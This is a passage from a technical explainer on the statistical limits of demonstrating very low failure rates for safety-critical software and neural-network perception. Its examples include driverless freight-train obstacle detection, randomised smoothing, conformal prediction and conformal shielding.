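| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (aircraft) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

These are best cases, because a single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a SIL 3 claim would then need 47 million hours. If the engineers then repair the fault, they have a different program. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only another long run without failures can show that it has not. The same applies to retraining a network.

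Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion per 10-hour flight. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

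Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program with ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while a program with one input a month needs 16 days. An emergency shutdown with a permitted failure probability of one in a hundred needs only 300 successful test demands. But even for these systems, some requirements are too strict to test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention a proposed British reactor whose protection system was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, which would take three billion test demands to show.

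IEC 61508 is somewhat inconsistent about probabilistic testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends it at SIL 4, but another concedes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Prior evidence, fleets and simulation

The rule of three ignores everything an engineer knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) include that knowledge by using Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with new data. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability of a further t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

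t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

An observer can count prior belief as b hours of earlier failure-free running, which replaces t₀ with b + t₀. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the company can test for only 1,000. Then b must be 999,000. The test supplies 0.1% of the required hours, so the observer must have believed almost the whole claim before the test.

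A good record with similar products doesn't justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success in the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this probability is 11/12, so the new product has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short.

In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that careful development and proof are evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault at all, which they call evidence for its "probability of perfection". An assessor might be 99 per cent confident that the median filter for three sensors is perfect. If it is, its failure rate is zero however long it runs. This argument can't help a camera network, which is already known to make mistakes.

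Fleets accumulate driving hours much faster than a test bench. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day cover 30 million hours in a month. These hours count as evidence only if all the cars run the same software, and carmakers often release updates. Somebody also has to notice every dangerous failure. If the software misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no crash and perhaps no record. The evidence also arrives after the public has taken the risk. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ per hour, the fleet would have about 300 dangerous failures in that month.

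Simulated driving puts nobody at risk, and a thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, would cover 30 million hours in four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but they say that the doubt is then about whether the test equipment and the program that judges each response can be trusted. Responses are easy to judge in a driving simulator because the simulator sets the position of each pedestrian, but its images are harder to trust. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator draws glare so badly that the results are worthless, a billion simulated hours can't raise anyone's confidence above 99 per cent.

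Littlewood and Strigini argue that the lowest failure rate engineers can credibly claim depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. They reject the fixed limit that others often attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

### Two channels and their shared causes

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. As in the earlier example of a camera and a radar, two channels that each miss one obstacle in a thousand together miss only one in a million, provided their misses are independent and the car brakes when either reports an obstacle. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 test obstacles without a miss to show that one channel misses at most one in a thousand, while showing directly that the pair misses at most one in a million would take three million.

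Suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as low sun. These shared misses occur once in 10,000 obstacles. The other misses coincide less than once in a million, which adds little, so the pair misses obstacles about a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggested. Adding a third channel doesn't reduce the shared misses if low sun affects it too.

Testing whether programs fail independently requires measuring a rate as small as the one claimed for the whole system, because engineers can't calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying the programs' individual rates until they know the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a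 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

Experiments with less reliable programs, where joint failures are common enough to count, have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed the result, although there was some debate about the experiments. They add that such experiments can refute independence but can never establish it for systems that almost never fail.

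Programmers who make the same mistake are one cause. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe another, which needs no shared mistake at all. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Suppose 99 scenes in 100 are so easy that neither of two detectors ever misses an obstacle, and in the remaining scene each misses with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the other. Each detector then misses one obstacle in a thousand overall, but the two miss together in

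0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of all cases, or one in 10,000. For cameras, a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road is probably hard for every detector, however different their designs.

Separate versions did still fail less often as a group than a single version did. The gain was just much smaller than multiplication suggests.

### A SIL 3 argument for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies redundancy to trains that run without staff on board, at up to 120 km/h, on ordinary open track. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

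The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear.

The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues cite reports that current detectors miss at least 2 per cent, so this is a plausible estimate but not a measurement of the proposed system. It also assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day:

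1. Both channels in a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. One module alone would therefore fail 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, which is over a thousand times too often.
3. All three modules fail together 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, about 300 times less often than the limit allows.

The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the second step. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) gives the corrected figure. A calculation with a probabilistic model checker also included faults in sensors, wiring and voters, but these made almost no difference.

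The result is 0.04 to the sixth power, so it depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. With two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss about one obstacle in 800,000. One channel misses 32,000 of those 800,000. If even two of the 32,000 also get past all five other channels, the system exceeds the limit. If a tenth of them did, the system would miss an obstacle about once in 3,000 hours.

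Gleirscher and colleagues justify hardware independence by pointing to separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring, which is a standard and good argument. They treat bad weather as a shared cause of failure that nobody can remove, and assume that at least one channel will recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm and stop the train. This assumption seems reasonable for dense fog, which makes successive images look alike, but less so for thin fog that hides only a distant obstacle.

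For the image processing itself, the paper proposes a statistical test but reports no results from it. A program finds the pixels that decided each channel's answer, and a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected by chance, checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. It is doubtful that this test measures the right thing. Two good detectors might fail it because both should rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, while two detectors that rely on different pixels might pass it and still both miss a dark object at dusk.

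The study also proposes a way to look for kinds of obstacle the network has never learned. It groups images that the network treats alike into classes, then draws random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared, many times over. If an unknown kind made up one image in a thousand, 10,000 random images would almost certainly include it. But this works only for kinds of obstacle that are in the database.

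The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy arguments only for random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues would certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer American standard for autonomous products. Peleska and colleagues think driverless high-speed passenger trains cannot currently be certified, because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

The design also brakes whenever any of six channels raises a false alarm, which is usually acceptable for a freight train but not for a car on a motorway.

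### Randomised smoothing

Two other statistical methods give guarantees about a network's individual answers. Randomised smoothing limits how far an image can change before the answer changes. It only needs to run the network, not analyse its weights, so it works for networks far too large for a verifier:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make a small batch of copies of the image, add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every brightness value, and run the network on each copy. Note the most common answer.
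3. Do the same with a larger batch and count how often that answer appears.
4. From the count, compute p, a lower limit on the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy.
5. If p is above one half, compute the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(2) is 0.977, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.

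The guarantee concerns the smoothed classifier, which always gives the network's most probable answer under noise. With the chosen confidence, its answer is the same for every image x′ that satisfies

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) < R

This holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If the images are a distance r apart, the probability of the answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half when r is less than R.

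Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 copies in the larger batch as "stop sign". By the rule of three, other classifications have a combined probability of at most 0.003, with 95 per cent confidence, so p is 0.997. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69, or 175 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The limit of 175 steps applies to the whole image. One brightness value could change by 175, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image could change by about 3 each. If all 24 million values in a camera image changed equally, each could change by only 0.04 steps. The system also has to run the network a thousand times per image. Noise of this strength makes the network less accurate, even if engineers train it on noisy images. As with other proofs of local robustness, the network's answer can be stable and still be wrong.

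### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses correctness. Instead of one answer, the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A high score means the network did badly.
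3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, return every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th lowest score is 0.8, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives "lorry" 0.55, "car" 0.30 and "clear road" 0.15, the set is {lorry, car}.

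If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20. It ranks 18th or better with a probability of at least 18/20, and in that case the set contains the true class. The guarantee holds for any network, although a bad one returns sets too large to be useful. The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 20 images is equally likely.

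The probability is an average over all images. If 5 per cent of images show night scenes, a system that is wrong on all of them and right on the rest still reaches 95 per cent. The method also cannot reach the strictest integrity levels. For α = 10⁻⁷, the position in step 3 exceeds n unless there are about 10 million labelled images. With fewer, the only valid set is the one that contains every class.

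At a more usual 95 per cent, a camera that takes 30 images a second still gets one or two sets wrong every second on average, so an engineer has to combine the guarantee with something else. Fränzle's *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?* proposes using the structure of the system and the laws of physics. For example, a lorry can't vanish between two images, so a controller can keep braking for a lorry that the camera briefly loses.

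### A shield that works with sets

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses these sets to restrict what a controller may do. The test case is a small simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft and follows a taxiway's centre line. The robot has 15 possible states, from five positions and three headings, and can go straight, left or right.

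They first build a shield for a robot that always knows its true state. For each state and action, a model checker computes the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a few steps, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ (here a chosen limit, not a failure rate). In operation, the conformal network returns a set of possible states, and the robot may take only actions that the shield permits in all of them. Suppose the set contains "pointing straight", where the shield permits going straight, left or right, and "pointing right", where it permits only straight or left. The robot may then go straight or left. If one state in the set permits only left and another only right, the robot has no permitted action and is stuck.

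Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit for a robot with perfect perception that never gets stuck. The probability of failure within m steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^m

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value tested, and 30 steps, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 96 per cent, so the theorem guarantees very little. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would require λ to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The paper leaves the corresponding guarantee for a robot with imperfect perception to future work.

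They measured the effect instead, using tables of the network's errors like those for TaxiNet. Failure was generally less likely with the sets than with a shield that relied on a single estimate. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot also finished more of its runs. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, the sets grew so large that the robot often got stuck and finished fewer runs, though on a taxiway a stuck robot can stop and call for help.

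The shield also changes the distribution of images the robot sees, which undermines the statistical guarantee. The labelled images came from robots placed at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some states more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot and repeating the procedure, but they haven't yet tested whether this restores the guarantee.

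### When conditions differ from the data

Even a very long test provides little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose a car completes 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, and one hour in 100,000 had low sun on a wet road. That makes 300 hours of low sun, so the rule of three can only show that the failure rate in that condition is below 3/300, or one per hundred hours. If the carmaker then sells the same car in a region where one hour in 100 has low sun on a wet road, the overall failure rate could be 10⁻⁴ per hour, a thousand times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

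Conformal sets have the same weakness. Suppose they contain the truth in 99 per cent of day images and 60 per cent of dusk images. If a tenth of the labelled images show dusk and the rest show day, average coverage is about 95 per cent. In a northern winter, when half the driving might be at dusk, average coverage falls to just under 80 per cent. An engineer who knows the new mix can give the dusk images more weight and recompute the threshold, but only if the labelled set contains some dusk images.

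A change in conditions can make redundant sensors fail from a shared cause. Two cameras that fail independently throughout a dry summer may both fail on the first day of snow, so a summer test of independence doesn't show that their failures will be independent in snow.

A smoothing certificate is different because it concerns one image and holds wherever that image came from. But it doesn't carry over from one condition to another. If fog changes each of 3,072 brightness values by 40 steps, the foggy image lies about 2,200 steps from the clear one, far outside the certificate's radius of 175. The system can compute a new certificate for the foggy image, but this would show only that the answer is stable. The accuracy measured on clear images no longer indicates how often the system is right in fog.

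Engineers can seek out a rare condition instead of waiting for it. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate in low sun on wet roads to 10⁻⁵ per hour, they would need 300,000 failure-free hours in those conditions, which is expensive but possible for a large fleet. This works only for conditions that someone has thought to look for. If a condition has never occurred in the data, the number of observed hours, n, is zero, and the rule of three gives no limit.
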